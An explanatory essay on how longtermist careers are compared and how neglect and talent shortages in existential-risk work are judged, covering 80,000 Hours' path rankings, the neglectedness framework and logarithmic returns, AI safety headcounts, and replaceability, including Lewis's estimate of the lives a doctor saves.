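# Which longtermist careers are most neglected, and how talent shortages in existential-risk work are assessed

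## Who compares longtermist careers, and on what terms

Longtermism is the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority. In Koehler, Todd and colleagues' *Benjamin Todd on varieties of longtermism* (2020), a recorded conversation between two staff members of a careers nonprofit, Benjamin Todd put the horizon at thousands or even millions of years. He also stated a stronger version of the view, that the very long-term effects of an action matter most. Someone who holds the weaker version, in which the far future is one large concern among several, can still want a job that serves it.

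Much of the work that longtermists recommend aims to reduce existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or of permanently destroying humanity's potential. The definition includes a civilisation that survives but stays in a terrible state for the rest of its history. Todd explained the focus on existential risk by distinguishing speed-ups from path changes. A speed-up brings a discovery forward by some years, so the world reaches the same destination sooner. A path change makes the destination better or worse. According to Todd, nearly all researchers who work on longtermism prioritise path changes.

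Longtermists agree less about timing, which affects career advice. Patient longtermists see reason to save and learn because they doubt that the present is a special time or expect later generations to understand the risks better. Urgent longtermists expect decisive moments within the next few decades. Some of them want people working now on a specific danger, such as advanced AI or an engineered pandemic. Others are unsure where the danger lies and prefer to reduce whatever raises risk in general, such as the chance of war between great powers. Anyone who ranks careers for longtermists relies on one of these views about timing, usually the urgent one.

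Earning to give means taking a well-paid job in order to donate part of the income. People in this field contrast it with direct work, where the job itself is the contribution. Career capital is anything a person accumulates that raises their later impact, such as skills, credentials, savings and connections. Field-building is work that brings people into a field, trains them and connects them to employers and funders. The examples in 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding* include writing a curriculum and teaching it online, matching newcomers with mentors, managing researchers and planning events.

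### Advisers, funders and employers

Most published comparisons of these careers come from 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that offers free career guides, a podcast, a job board and one-to-one advice. Benjamin Todd and William MacAskill started it in 2011, when both were about to leave Oxford, after a lecture on their early ideas led several people in the audience to change their plans. The name refers to the number of hours in a working life, at 40 hours a week, 50 weeks a year, for 40 years. By early 2026 its advisers had spoken one-to-one with more than 7,500 people, and more than 3,000 people had told 80,000 Hours that it had led them to significantly change their career plans. The second figure counts people who expect to do more good, and it is harder to find out whether they did.

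80,000 Hours is part of effective altruism, a movement of people who try to use evidence and reasoning to find the best ways to help others. In early 2025 it shifted its focus towards AI, which had been its top-ranked problem since 2016. It writes mainly for people aged 18 to 45 in English-speaking countries, and it aims its list of high-impact paths at unusually ambitious and high-performing readers. The list will probably fit readers outside that group less well.

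Probably Good, a younger careers nonprofit, has the same broad goal, but its stated mission emphasises helping people have more impact given their own values, circumstances and motivations. It tends to send readers who already strongly endorse longtermism to 80,000 Hours, because the older organisation has specialised in the problems they care about. This division of labour is sensible, but it leaves committed longtermists with one dominant source of advice and few independent checks on it.

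Funders compare careers too, since their grants determine which jobs exist. Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until 2025, is the largest philanthropic funder of this work. The Long-Term Future Fund makes smaller grants, many to individuals, and has paid people to study or do research independently. Longview Philanthropy advises wealthy donors. The Survival and Flourishing Fund distributes money largely from Jaan Tallinn, an engineer who helped build Skype.

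The remaining group is employers, including research nonprofits, AI companies with safety teams, think tanks, universities and government offices. They know things advisers don't, such as how good the second-best applicant was. But each employer sees only its own applicants and has a reason to encourage as many applications as possible.

These groups overlap a good deal. Coefficient Giving is 80,000 Hours' biggest funder and also an employer in the field, and the advisers consult experts from the same circle when they decide which jobs to recommend. Agreement between an adviser, a funder and an employer is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if the three were independent, though the overlap doesn't make the advice wrong. *Thoughts on 80,000 Hours' research*, by an incoming 80,000 Hours staff member, describes a related bias. The organisation's knowledge grew outward from the effective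 altruism community, so it rarely misses openings at organisations in that community but often misses good jobs elsewhere. It then features the familiar jobs more, even where an unfamiliar one would do more good.

### Ranking paths

80,000 Hours organises its advice around paths, meaning routes to particular roles on particular problems. In September 2025 it ranked eleven paths roughly by expected impact, assuming a person would fit each equally well, and listed further options unranked. By June 2026 a new list, *Top career paths*, had replaced the ranking. It has 24 entries, six of them labelled "Key bottleneck". Entries within each group are in alphabetical order, with unfinished guides at the end, so the order does not reflect merit.

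| Path | Rank, September 2025 | Status, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI governance and policy | 1 | Now three entries: technical governance (key bottleneck), AI policy and strategy research, AI policy in the US government |
| AI safety technical research | 2 | Listed |
| Pandemic prevention and biosecurity | 3 | Key bottleneck |
| Information security | 4 | Listed, as AI security |
| AI hardware | 5 | Listed |
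| China-related AI safety and governance | 6 | Listed |
| Grantmaking | 7 | Key bottleneck |
| Field-building | 8 | Now two entries: AI safety (key bottleneck) and effective altruism |
| Nuclear weapons safety and security | 9 | Listed |
| Operations | 10 | Replaced by scaling organisations (key bottleneck) |
| Global priorities research | 11 | No entry under that name |

The sixth bottleneck is US electoral politics, which was not in the 2025 ranking. The other entries are AI safety advocacy, congressional staffing, diplomacy, earning to give, forecasting, founding new organisations, journalism, macrostrategy research (work on how AI will transform the world and what to prioritise as a result), public thought leadership and research management. 80,000 Hours had by August 2026 published full reviews of several paths marked "coming soon" in the June list, including technical governance and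 scaling organisations.

The two lists measure different things, so together they don't show that grantmaking rose and technical research fell. The 2025 order reflects a judgement about how much good a typical person could do in each path, while the 2026 label reflects one about what the field is short of. Technical AI safety research could be as valuable as ever and still go without the label, because enough people are now trying to enter it. The 2026 list also gives no figures for how short any path is, so readers have to take the labels on trust or look for evidence elsewhere.

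A career that these lists call neglected may be neglected only by a particular group. 80,000 Hours' *In which career can you make the most difference?* (2014) picked out some promising paths that its own members had largely neglected: party politics, international organisations, managing programmes at a foundation, journalism, the policy side of the civil service, and marketing. The world has plenty of journalists and party workers, but 80,000 Hours had noticed that few of them shared its readers' aims. This narrower kind of neglect may be the relevant one if those aims change how a person does the job. Two of the six paths, party politics and managing foundation programmes, closely resembled paths that 80,000 Hours labelled key bottlenecks twelve years later.

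### Starting from aptitudes

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell and of Open Philanthropy, proposed in 2021 that people start instead by choosing an aptitude, a kind of skill they can build in many different jobs, often outside effective altruism, and later apply to longtermist work. He covered mostly the same jobs as 80,000 Hours. His nine aptitudes covered building and running organisations, rising within political or bureaucratic institutions, research on core longtermist questions, communication, entrepreneurship, community building, software engineering, information security, and academia.

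The practical case for this approach is that people get feedback sooner from testing an aptitude than from seeking a particular job on a particular problem. Getting such a job depends heavily on what is open that year, so a rejection teaches them little. Someone who wants to run organisations can take an operations job at any small, growing company and see whether they are promoted and whether colleagues would recommend them warmly. Karnofsky roughly guessed that after a year of full-time independent research, someone with an excellent fit would mostly have reached the early milestones of writing up several original points and having a few respected readers agree with them. Communicators could expect to have a fair idea of their prospects in two to three years.

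Karnofsky declined to rank the aptitudes because differences between people within one aptitude probably far exceed the differences between aptitudes. An outstanding communicator accomplishes far more than a researcher barely holding on to a job. One resulting rule of thumb was to choose the aptitude in which the fewest people are more in demand than you.

That claim about variation is a judgement from experience, offered without data, but it has support from the other camp. Todd raised a worry with Koehler and colleagues about publishing lists at all: someone nudged towards economics by 80,000 Hours might scrape through a doctorate and become a passable economist when they could have been a brilliant psychologist. 80,000 Hours also advises people early in their careers to pick a broad skill before narrowing to a path, so the two approaches differ less for a 22-year-old than for a 40-year-old.

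Aptitudes don't indicate where work is needed. Someone can build a strong aptitude and find that the field already has enough people with it, and Karnofsky warned that none of the nine aptitudes guarantees a job. To learn what the field lacks, job seekers have relied on a series of broader messages from the advisers.

### Money, then people, then skills

The effective altruism movement at first lacked money. Todd recalled in *Benjamin Todd on what the effective altruism community most needs* (Koehler, Todd and colleagues, 2020) that early salaries at 80,000 Hours were about £15,000 a year, so another $100,000 would have paid for four people. Earning to give therefore looked excellent, and it became the movement's most distinctive career path.

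After large donors arrived, 80,000 Hours' *Why you should focus more on talent gaps, not funding gaps* (2015) argued that the movement was still behaving as if it were short of money. Open Philanthropy might eventually give away as much as $8 billion. Assuming a 5% return, it would have to spend $400 million a year to keep that sum from growing and another $200 million a year to spend it down over 40 years, while its grants at the time came to several tens of millions. No comparable increase was coming in the number of people able to use the money. In AI safety, two research centres had recently won large grants and might not find enough good researchers to fill their posts. The article argued that raising salaries would not help much because the skills took years to acquire and few people were interested in the work.

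The article made exceptions for groups campaigning against factory farming, which had keen volunteers but no money to hire them, and for direct cash transfers to the world's poorest people, which could have used far more money than anyone was giving. But readers remembered the phrase "talent gap", and many took it to mean that talented people were in demand.

In *Think twice before talking about 'talent gaps'* (November 2018), 80,000 Hours accepted part of the blame for the confusion and replaced the general claim with narrower ones. For example, it said that work on AI was short of machine learning researchers who understood the safety problem and could do field-defining work, people able to run a nonprofit of under 50 staff, and people with the standing to hold influential government posts. On this account, employers struggle to hire because they need something rare, so a gap may be evidence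 that most people cannot fill it. The article put typical acceptance rates at 1 to 10% of applicants, so even an employer three times as keen to hire as average would turn most of them away.

The correction came late for some readers. Richard Ngo's *The career and the community* (2019) called "talent-constrained" a very misleading phrase that had led capable recent graduates to look for jobs in the movement, fail to find them and become disillusioned with it. Ngo had made a similar mistake, starting a job search convinced that getting into AI safety would be easy. Ngo had picked up that belief from other students, not from any article.

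Ngo also thought the replacement phrase would mislead people. Those told that the field lacks skills would try to acquire skills, but much of what makes someone influential is other kinds of career capital. For example, Ngo attributed the promise of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Washington think tank, as much to its leaders' networks, credentials and familiarity with US politics as to their skills. Ngo therefore argued that most graduates should spend their first few years building career capital outside the movement, and that they might be more than ten times as valuable when they returned.

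One part of this criticism, that the slogan misled people, is well supported. 80,000 Hours conceded the confusion, and Todd said in the 2020 conversation that a new graduate without specific training might find it even harder to get a job in these areas than in 2016. The tenfold figure, however, is a guess. Ngo flagged it as very uncertain and described many claims in the same post as unsubstantiated.

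By 2020 Todd was describing the history as a sequence of stages, and he had added a shortage of organisations with enough managers to hire and train people. That shortage has become the main theme of recent advice. 80,000 Hours' 2026 career review, *Scaling organisations making AI go well*, reports that philanthropic funding is growing significantly and that employers often struggle to fill senior posts such as chief operating officer or head of recruiting. The evidence includes interviews with experts, who called these jobs significant bottlenecks.

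Each of these messages may have been roughly right when it appeared, but someone who spends five years training because of one will be looking for work after the advice has changed. The advisers' headline message is therefore a poor guide to two questions a job seeker needs answered: where would one more person be most valuable, and how could anyone know? The 2015 article had already explained why the second question is hard. A donor can fund more of a standard programme, ideally test it in a randomised trial, and expand it if it works, but nobody can add the same person to a field twice and compare the results.

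## When neglect makes extra work more valuable

People deciding where one more person would be most valuable usually look first to areas where few people already work. A problem or kind of work is more neglected the fewer people and the less money it has relative to its size. The argument for favoring neglected areas is that returns diminish, because people tend to take the best opportunities first and leave less valuable ones for those who come later.

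### Problems, roles and vacancies

Advisers and job seekers use "neglected" to describe problems, kinds of role and single vacancies, and one of these can be neglected when another is not. AI safety is a small field, with about 1,100 people by a 2025 count, yet employers there reject most applicants. A field can also be well staffed overall but lack people for one kind of role. If it has 500 researchers and one competent recruiter, a second recruiter may add more than another researcher, but a headcount of the whole field would not show the shortage of recruiters.

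A vacancy with few applicants is weak evidence that extra work would be more valuable. The job may be important but obscure, the pay may be bad, or almost nobody may meet the requirements. Applicant numbers are mainly useful for predicting what would happen if one candidate declined the job. Even then, they help little, because the result depends on how good the next-best applicant is.

Nearly all the published theory concerns whole problems. Anyone who uses it to pick a role is stretching it.

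### A product of three ratios

80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* sets out the standard version of that theory, which builds on an earlier one from Coefficient Giving. It breaks the good done by one extra person into three factors:

good done / extra person = (good done / % of problem solved) × (% of problem solved / % increase in resources) × (% increase in resources / extra person)

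Scale is the good done per % of the problem solved, solvability (which many writers call tractability) is the % of the problem solved per % increase in resources, and neglectedness is the % increase in resources per extra person. When the three are multiplied, the shared terms cancel, leaving the good done per extra person. Because scale is a separate factor, neglectedness here depends only on how many people or dollars the problem already has.

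Some invented numbers show how it works for two fields that differ only in size.

| Factor | What it measures | Field of 1,000 | Field of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale | Good done per 1% of the problem solved | 100 units | 100 units |
| Solvability | % of the problem solved per 1% more workers | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Neglectedness | % more workers per extra person | 0.1 | 2 |
| Product | Good done per extra person | 1 unit | 20 units |

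*Against neglectedness*, a critical essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the importance, tractability and neglectedness (ITN) formula only restates "good done per extra person". The middle terms cancel, so the equation would still hold if they were replaced with an unrelated quantity. The essay also notes that solvability is undefined for a problem nobody has worked on, because any increase from zero is infinite in percentage terms. A 2025 reply, *Responding to various criticisms of the ITN framework*, points out that the formula is the chain rule from calculus, so it holds whether or not returns diminish.

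Both points are correct, and together they mean that no recommendation follows from the formula alone. The advice to seek out neglected problems also depends on the assumption, in the solvability row of the table, that 1% more workers solves the same share of the problem whether that 1% is ten people or half a person.

### The logarithmic rule

That assumption means that progress grows with the logarithm of the number of workers. Total progress is then P = k ln N, where N is the number of workers and k reflects how important and tractable the problem is. The value of one more worker is the slope of that curve, k/N. If two fields have the same k, a person joining a field of 50 contributes 1,000/50 = 20 times as much as a person joining a field of 1,000. (Adding a whole person, rather than an infinitesimal one, gives 19.8.) The current guide, 80,000 Hours' *How to choose which world problem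 to focus on*, gives the same rule in words, saying that a problem with ten times the resources is roughly ten times harder to make progress on.

In 2014, Owen Cotton-Barratt of the Future of Humanity Institute, a now-closed research group at Oxford, made the original case for using this curve to set priorities. Suppose a field contains many separate problems whose difficulties are spread fairly evenly across several orders of magnitude, and harder problems are no more valuable on average than easy ones. For example, ten problems might take about one year of work each, ten might take ten years each, and ten might take a hundred years each. Solving the first group takes 10 years, the second 100 and the third 1,000, but each group yields about the same benefit. Each tenfold increase in work therefore produces about the same amount of progress, which makes the curve logarithmic.

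The result doesn't require people to choose problems well. Cotton-Barratt got roughly the same curve whether workers started with the problems that had the best ratio of benefit to cost or knew nothing about the problems and worked on all of them at once. In the second case, the value of further work declined somewhat more slowly. In a model with 100 problems, each 5% harder than the last, doubling the work from 1,000 to 2,000 units cut the value of further work by a factor of 1.4, rather than the 2 predicted by the logarithmic rule.

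He had to exclude fields in which one discovery matters far more than the rest. This makes his conclusion harder to apply to AI safety, where some researchers hope for such a discovery.

The evidence for logarithmic returns is suggestive. Cotton-Barratt credits the philosopher Nicholas Rescher, who noticed in 1978 that first-rate scientific discoveries arrived at a steady rate while resources grew exponentially, as logarithmic returns would predict. New drug approvals in the United States show the same pattern. But the logarithmic curve fits worst at the start and end of a field. One study that Cotton-Barratt cites compared the number of first-rate contributors with the total number of contributors, and found a logarithmic relationship in mature fields and a square-root one in young fields. If progress grows with the square root of N, the person joining the field of 50 contributes only about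 4.5 times as much as the person joining the field of 1,000.

80,000 Hours also cites research by four economists who found that it takes ever more researchers to keep up the pace of innovation, for example in shrinking semiconductors. A good objection appears in the discussion under *Is neglectedness a strong predictor of marginal impact*, another Effective Altruism Forum post. Although doubling the number of transistors on a chip took 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, each researcher was adding about 58,000 times as many transistors a year. Returns therefore fell only if one counts doublings rather than transistors. The output of existential-risk work is a lower probability of catastrophe, which nobody can measure from year to year, so this evidence can't settle how its returns change as more people work on it.

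### Teams that are too small

80,000 Hours' current guide says that returns can increase while fewer than about 100 people work on an issue, a range that includes the 50 in the standard example. The rule that neglect makes extra work more valuable is therefore least reliable for the most neglected issues, where it predicts the largest gains. The older framework article expressed less confidence that returns increase even at small scales, because early workers also produce valuable information about whether the problem is worth pursuing.

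The simplest reason for returns to rise is that some projects need a minimum amount of set-up work before they can achieve anything. Suppose a laboratory inspection scheme needs six specialists before it can inspect anything. The first five achieve nothing by themselves, so the sixth appears to achieve everything. *A cause can be too neglected* recommends judging such a cause by what it could do once the set-up work is done and further resources have arrived. For someone considering becoming the second specialist, the main question is whether four more will join.

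Donny Feng argues more broadly in a recent critique that returns in most real cases follow an S-shaped curve, which rises slowly at first, then steeply, then flattens. One of his examples is solar power. Solar and smaller renewable technologies together attracted $386 billion of investment in the first half of 2025, yet solar still supplies only about 7% of the world's electricity. More investment lowers costs and speeds up adoption, so he thinks a rule that favours neglected technologies would miss the steep part of the curve.

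Cotton-Barratt had used the same phenomenon to argue the opposite. Each doubling of production tends to cut costs by a fixed percentage, so the first thousand panels lower the cost more than the next thousand do. Feng can answer that a 1% saving is worth more in a huge market. The example therefore shows that a crowded field can still be a good one, but it doesn't show that the S-curve is normal.

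A related difficulty arises with work that pays off only when it is finished. *Against neglectedness* cites eradicating a disease and building AI that is safe only if every part of the design is right. It argues that if such a job takes a fixed amount of effort, every hour contributes equally and diminishing returns are largely irrelevant.

This objection is much weaker when nobody knows how much effort a problem will take. Cotton-Barratt (2014) treats this case separately in *Estimating cost-effectiveness for problems of unknown difficulty*. Suppose a problem is equally likely to need 1 to 10, 10 to 100, 100 to 1,000 or 1,000 to 10,000 person-years, with the odds spread evenly on a logarithmic scale within each band. After 50 person-years without success, the next person-year has about a 0.37% chance of solving the problem. After 1,000, the chance is about 0.043%. An extra person-year is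 still more likely to solve the less-worked problem, but by a factor of between eight and nine instead of 20.

### Neglected for good reasons

Some problems have few workers because little can be done about them. 80,000 Hours gives the example of research into the causes of ageing, which is enormous in scale and gets little direct attention, partly because many scientists think it is too hard. In the formula, low solvability should cancel the high score for neglect, but solvability is the hardest factor to estimate. According to *Is neglectedness a strong predictor of marginal impact*, 80,000 Hours' solvability scores at the time were nearly the same for every problem. A problem's rank therefore depended almost entirely on its scale and headcount.

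The same post explains why equal scores are suspicious. If everyone else choosing between two fields shared your values and knew the facts, they would keep moving to whichever field offered more until an extra person did equal good in both. If one field ended up with 1,000 people and the other with 50, k would have to be 20 times higher in the larger field, and the smaller one would offer no advantage. A field with nobody in it would be a worse choice than either. Real people are less informed and agree less closely, but some know things a newcomer doesn't. If their knowledge justified a k five times higher in the larger field, the smaller field's advantage would shrink from twentyfold to fourfold.

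So it matters why a problem is neglected. The post suggests looking for problems that other people undervalue given one's own values, since that kind of neglect doesn't indicate a bad opportunity. 80,000 Hours similarly argues, in discussing longtermism, that someone who cares about a thing X times as much as the average person should expect to have X times the impact, by their own values, by working on it. Most people and institutions give little weight to future generations, so a longtermist has a decent reason to expect more impact from AI safety than from cancer research.

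Neglect is a much weaker reason to prefer one longtermist job to another, because the people who fund and recommend those jobs already share the job seeker's values and have looked for the best opportunities. Neglect within the field is probably more informative when it comes from workers' tastes. Funders can pay for a dull or low-status post but can't make anyone want it, and a post that stays empty for that reason may be as valuable as a popular one.

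Dickens (2016), in *Evaluation frameworks*, reaches a compatible conclusion by a different argument. He accepts the three factors for comparing whole causes but thinks they work poorly for comparing options within a cause. For those options, he would estimate the marginal impact directly, meaning the difference one more person or dollar makes, and ask how strong the evidence for the estimate is. Most people deciding between job offers are comparing options within a cause.

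Oesterheld (2017), in *Complications in evaluating neglectedness*, objects to inferring the value of extra work from a headcount. People use headcounts because they are easy to get, but Oesterheld argues that diminishing-returns curves differ in both scale and shape between problems. A big problem, for example, has more easy work and takes longer to exhaust. Replying to these points under *Against neglectedness*, 80,000 Hours agreed that they probably narrow the gap between AI safety and climate change, but not by enough to reverse the order. It added that it already thought the overall gap was narrower than the raw scores implied. That is a reasonable defence of the ranking, but it means readers can't take the multiples literally.

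*Neglectedness is overrated* rejects the heuristic more completely. Slavery ended in the British Empire and the United States through mass movements and broad coalitions, and nobody involved was looking for an obscure cause. This history shows that crowded causes can achieve a great deal, but not how much the last person to join a coalition added, which is what a job seeker needs to know.

### Workers on the way and workers next door

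The number of people working on a problem today can be a poor guide to how neglected it is when many more are about to join them. How much the newcomers matter depends on the kind of work. Malaria nets wear out after about two years, so the value of another net depends on how many nets people are distributing now. But a vaccine needs to be invented only once, so the value of more research depends on all the research people do on it, past and future.

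The value of much existential-risk research depends on the total amount done by the time the danger arrives. If a field of 50 people does 5,000 person-years of work by then, one extra year adds 1/5,000 to the total, whether someone does it now or at the end. Early work is more valuable only if it improves later work, for instance because early workers find out which questions matter or become the supervisors newcomers will need. This is relevant to AI safety because of the donations the field is expected to receive.

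Counts also omit people who help unintentionally. Few scientists study the causes of ageing directly, but most progress on it probably comes from ordinary biomedical research. In AI, the equivalent would be product engineers who make models more reliable for commercial reasons. 80,000 Hours usually counts only direct effort and accounts for indirect effort by lowering its estimate of the problem's solvability, reasoning that others will already have tried many of the promising approaches.

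The correction works if people make it. *The important neglected tractable framework needs to be applied with care* describes the opposite habit, in which people count one observation three times. A neglected problem scores well for neglect, then for importance because it remains unsolved, then for tractability because nobody has tried the obvious things. Crude totals of the resources devoted to a problem can also be too high. Climate totals, for example, include both campaigners who promote nuclear power and those who fight it, even where their efforts cancel out.

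### How many people work on these risks

The best-documented headcounts are for AI safety. For some years, introductions to the subject put the number at about 300 people, but a commenter on *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* noticed that at least two of them relied on the same database, AI Watch. That post estimated a total of about 400 in 2022. Its successor, quoted in *What happened to the only 400 people work in AI safety*, estimated 1,100 full-time equivalents in 2025, with 600 in technical work and 500 in non-technical work such as governance and advocacy.

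Taken at face value, those totals imply that, all else equal, one more person in 2025 contributed about 36% as much as one more person in 2022. The balance within the field also changed. The 2022 estimate included roughly 300 technical and 100 non-technical workers, so the logarithmic rule would have favoured non-technical work by three to one. By 2025, that advantage had fallen to 1.2 to one.

That remaining difference is smaller than the likely errors. The 2025 count covers people at organisations known for AI safety, with staff numbers estimated largely from their websites. It listed 10 technical staff at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, but a researcher there said the number was about 18. Someone at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence guessed that only about a quarter of the 25 people listed there did relevant work. Another writer extrapolated the figures to about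 1,400 people for 2026. A grantmaker at Coefficient Giving replied that this was probably too low, because the 2025 estimates had undercounted staff at AI companies and missed relevant researchers in universities.

An undercount matters less for comparing whole problems. On 80,000 Hours' scoring scale, two points represent a factor of ten, and 80,000 Hours regards a gap of three points or fewer as a close call. If the true number of people working on AI safety in 2025 was 2,200 instead of 1,100, AI safety would lose 0.6 of a point. That changes little in a comparison with a problem that a million people work on, but a twofold error can reverse the ranking of two specialities within AI safety.

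The people working on biosecurity and nuclear risk are harder to count because many of them work in related fields. Public health agencies, vaccine companies, defence ministries and arms-control diplomats all affect these risks, mostly without seeing human extinction as their concern. Biosecurity looks tiny if a count includes only specialists in extinction-level pandemics, but crowded if it includes everyone who works on infectious disease. 80,000 Hours warns that narrow definitions tend to make a problem look more neglected, and that scale and headcount must refer to the same definition. In an older profile, it called nuclear security "likely less neglected than other problems". The movement to reduce nuclear risk dates from the 1950s, decades before most work on AI risk.

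Someone choosing a career also has to decide whether to measure neglect by people or money. 80,000 Hours' scoring guide says to use whichever resource makes the problem look more crowded. A commenter on *Against neglectedness* proposed calculating a field's effective resources as the square root of funding times the square root of talent. Under this formula, if funding quadruples while the number of people stays the same, an extra person adds twice as much to effective resources as before.

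But combining this with logarithmic returns removes the effect. The logarithm of the product splits into half the logarithm of funding plus half the logarithm of talent, so the value of another person is again proportional to 1/N, however much money there is. On that model, a rich field with few people is no better for a job seeker than a poor field with equally few. The model still assumes that the poor field can pay its workers and that one worker can substitute for another. Feng advises people choosing careers to check both assumptions by asking what is holding the field back.

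## What would happen if someone else took the job

Counting the people in a field often overstates how much each newcomer adds to it. If the newcomer had turned the job down, the employer might have hired the runner-up, and the field would be the same size. The counterfactual impact of a choice is the difference between what happens and what would have happened without that choice. Replaceability is how similar the outcome would be if the next available person took the job. If a surgeon performs 100 life-saving operations but another surgeon would have performed most of them, the first surgeon's counterfactual impact is far fewer than 100 lives saved.

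### A charity job or a donation

*Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference* (MacAskill, 2013) uses replaceability to argue for earning to give. Sophie, a hypothetical graduate, can work for a charity on $50,000 a year, or take a job paying $150,000 and donate two-thirds of it. Three of the reasons for preferring the higher-paid job do not depend on who else would take either job. Her $100,000 donation pays for two charity workers. She can give it to the most effective charity, whereas an employee has to work where there is a vacancy. She can also switch causes when the evidence changes.

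The replaceability argument adds four steps:

1. Charity jobs are competitive, so if Sophie declines, the charity will hire someone else to do the same work.
2. If the charity selects well, this person will be slightly worse at it. Sophie would save ten lives a week and the substitute nine.
3. The difference Sophie makes is the gap between them, one life a week.
4. Someone else would take the lucrative job too, but that person would give away very little. Nearly all of Sophie's donations are therefore a difference she makes.

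MacAskill then multiplied the advantages. Sophie could fund two workers, at a charity ten times as cost-effective as the one she would have joined, and half the benefit of her own charity work would have happened without her. That makes her donations 2 × 10 × 2 = 40 times as valuable as her work. One half is a cautious assumption. In the example of ten lives and nine, nine-tenths of the benefit would have happened anyway, which would give a multiple of 200. The largest factor is the choice of a better charity, so the multiple falls to four for someone with an offer from the organisation they would otherwise donate to.

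The argument also leaves out the effects on other jobs. If Sophie takes the charity job, the person who would otherwise have taken it does something else, perhaps something nearly as useful. The workers her donations pay for also have to leave other jobs. MacAskill acknowledged in a footnote that replacement could be considerably more complex than in the example. He set the matter aside because it didn't affect the philosophical point, but it does affect the numbers.

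### Following the chain

Todd (2012) had already addressed this complication in a master's thesis, *Which ethical careers make a difference?* He called comparing a worker with the hypothetical replacement the Simple Analysis. It leaves out the Iteration Effect, in which the replacement leaves a gap somewhere else, someone else fills it, and so on. His Sophisticated Analysis adds up the effect of every step.

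Suppose a field has three equally important jobs and four people who could do any of them, producing 10, 9, 8 and 6 units a year. Sophie is the best of the four. With her, the top three people hold the jobs and produce 27 units. Without her, the other three hold the jobs and produce 9 + 8 + 6 = 23. Her counterfactual impact is 4 units, although she is only 1 unit better than the runner-up for her own job.

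Now suppose the jobs differ in importance, so that the same person achieves half as much in the second job as in the first, and a quarter as much in the third. The field produces 10 + 4.5 + 2 = 16.5 units with Sophie and 9 + 4 + 1.5 = 14.5 without her, so she adds 2 units.

| Way of counting Sophie's impact | Equal jobs | Unequal jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Her own output | 10 | 10 |
| Her output minus the runner-up's in the same job | 1 | 1 |
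| Her output minus what the person at the edge of the field would produce in her job | 4 | 4 |
| The whole field's output with her, minus its output without her | 4 | 2 |

The last row is the correct measure, but nobody can observe it. The row above it uses an idea from baseball, where analysts compare a player with the substitute the team would call up. This measure is right when the jobs are equally important, but it overstates Sophie's impact when the people she displaces end up in less important jobs. It is practical because most people have some idea of what a barely employable person in their field can do.

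Comparing a candidate only with the runner-up misleadingly favours small fields. If 100 people compete for 10 jobs in one field and 1,000 compete for 100 in another, the next-best person will tend to be further behind in the smaller field. The candidate therefore seems harder to replace there, even though the competition is equally stiff and, in either field, everyone below would move up if the candidate turned the job down.

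Real chains are less tidy than this. The employer might otherwise have left the post empty, in which case taking it displaces no one. A displaced candidate may go to work at a bank, or find a job that suits them better than the one they lost. Todd still argued in the thesis that the consequences of taking a job, including the whole chain, usually determine which career is ethically preferable. That may be true in principle, but it is little help to someone who can't trace the chain past the first displaced candidate.

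Economists offer a way to estimate one part of it. 80,000 Hours' *What does economics tell us about replaceability?* (2014) asks how many extra jobs of a given kind come into being when one more person looks for one. The newcomer pushes wages down very slightly. Employers respond by hiring a little more, and some existing workers respond by going elsewhere. In the textbook model this gives

extra jobs = D / (D + S)

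where D is how strongly employers' hiring responds to wages and S is how strongly workers' willingness to take these jobs does. If the two respond equally, the newcomer adds half a job. If workers respond three times as strongly as employers, the newcomer adds a quarter of one.

80,000 Hours made tentative guesses for several kinds of work:

- Close to zero where the number of places is fixed, as in medical school.
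- Less than 0.5 in banking and consultancy, because people there can easily do something else.
- Between 0.5 and 1 in charities, because people who work there strongly want to.
- Close to 1 in highly specialised jobs where the employer will hire anyone above a certain standard and can't find enough of them. GiveWell was the example.

These guesses come from reasoning about incentives, because economists have few estimates for individual industries. The figure for charities is hard to reconcile with MacAskill's premise that a charity would hire someone else. It also depends on wages adjusting. A nonprofit with a grant for one post at an advertised salary will hire one person however many apply, so it probably resembles the medical school more than the market. The figure for specialised jobs seems more reliable, and it applies to many of the posts that existential-risk employers describe as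 hard to fill.

### How many lives a doctor saves

The most detailed published calculation of one person's counterfactual impact is by Gregory Lewis and concerns doctors in Britain. Lewis trained as a doctor and later left clinical practice.

Lewis first estimates the average benefit per doctor in 80,000 Hours' *How many lives does a doctor save? (Part 1)*. Researchers had credited medical care with about five years of the 30-year rise in life expectancy, plus relief from about five years of poor health. Lewis counts each year of poor health as a quarter of a year lost, so the total benefit is 6.25 healthy years per person. Britain has about three doctors per 1,000 people, so each doctor's share is 6,250 / 3, or about 2,100 healthy years. At 30 healthy years to a life, that is 70 lives over a career.

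80,000 Hours' *How many lives does a doctor save? (Part 2)* estimates the effect of adding one more doctor. Across countries, ill health falls steeply as the number of doctors rises from zero to 50 per 100,000 people, and barely falls after that. Britain has about 300 per 100,000. On the fitted curve, one more would save those 100,000 people about five years of healthy life annually, or 200 over a 40-year career.

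| Step | Healthy years gained per career | Lives saved |
|---|---|---|
| Share the benefits of medicine equally among doctors | 2,100 | 70 |
| Count only what one more doctor adds | 200 | 7 |
| Allow for wealth, education and other influences on health | 100 | about 3 |
| Allow for other health workers and for rival applicants to medical school | about 40 | 1 or 2 |

The 100 in the third row comes from a statistical model in which the link between doctors and health was no longer statistically significant, so the true figure could be zero. For the last row, Lewis proposed dividing by at least two because nurses and other staff deserve part of the credit, and by at least two again because medical schools have a fixed number of places and would give this doctor's place to someone else. That would leave 25 healthy years or fewer, so a final guess of one or two lives is slightly generous. *Can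 one person make a difference*, a version of the estimate for a career guide, gives five lives. 80,000 Hours' *How many lives does a doctor save? (Part 3)* estimates that a British medical career does about as much good as a $20,000 donation to one of GiveWell's top charities.

The rival applicant accounts for only one of the corrections in this example, a halving near the end, though people often cite the example to illustrate replaceability. The fall from 70 to 7 comes from diminishing returns. The two are connected, because colleagues can also replace a worker. When Lewis left, the remaining doctors took over his most important work and dropped their own least important work. This is easy for a health service with some 210,000 doctors but not for a research group of six, so the result for doctors is a poor guide to what happens when someone turns down a job in a small field. The calculation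 also holds only while few people act on it. If everyone who wanted to be a doctor read it and did something else, one more doctor would become very valuable.

### Why 80,000 Hours changed its emphasis

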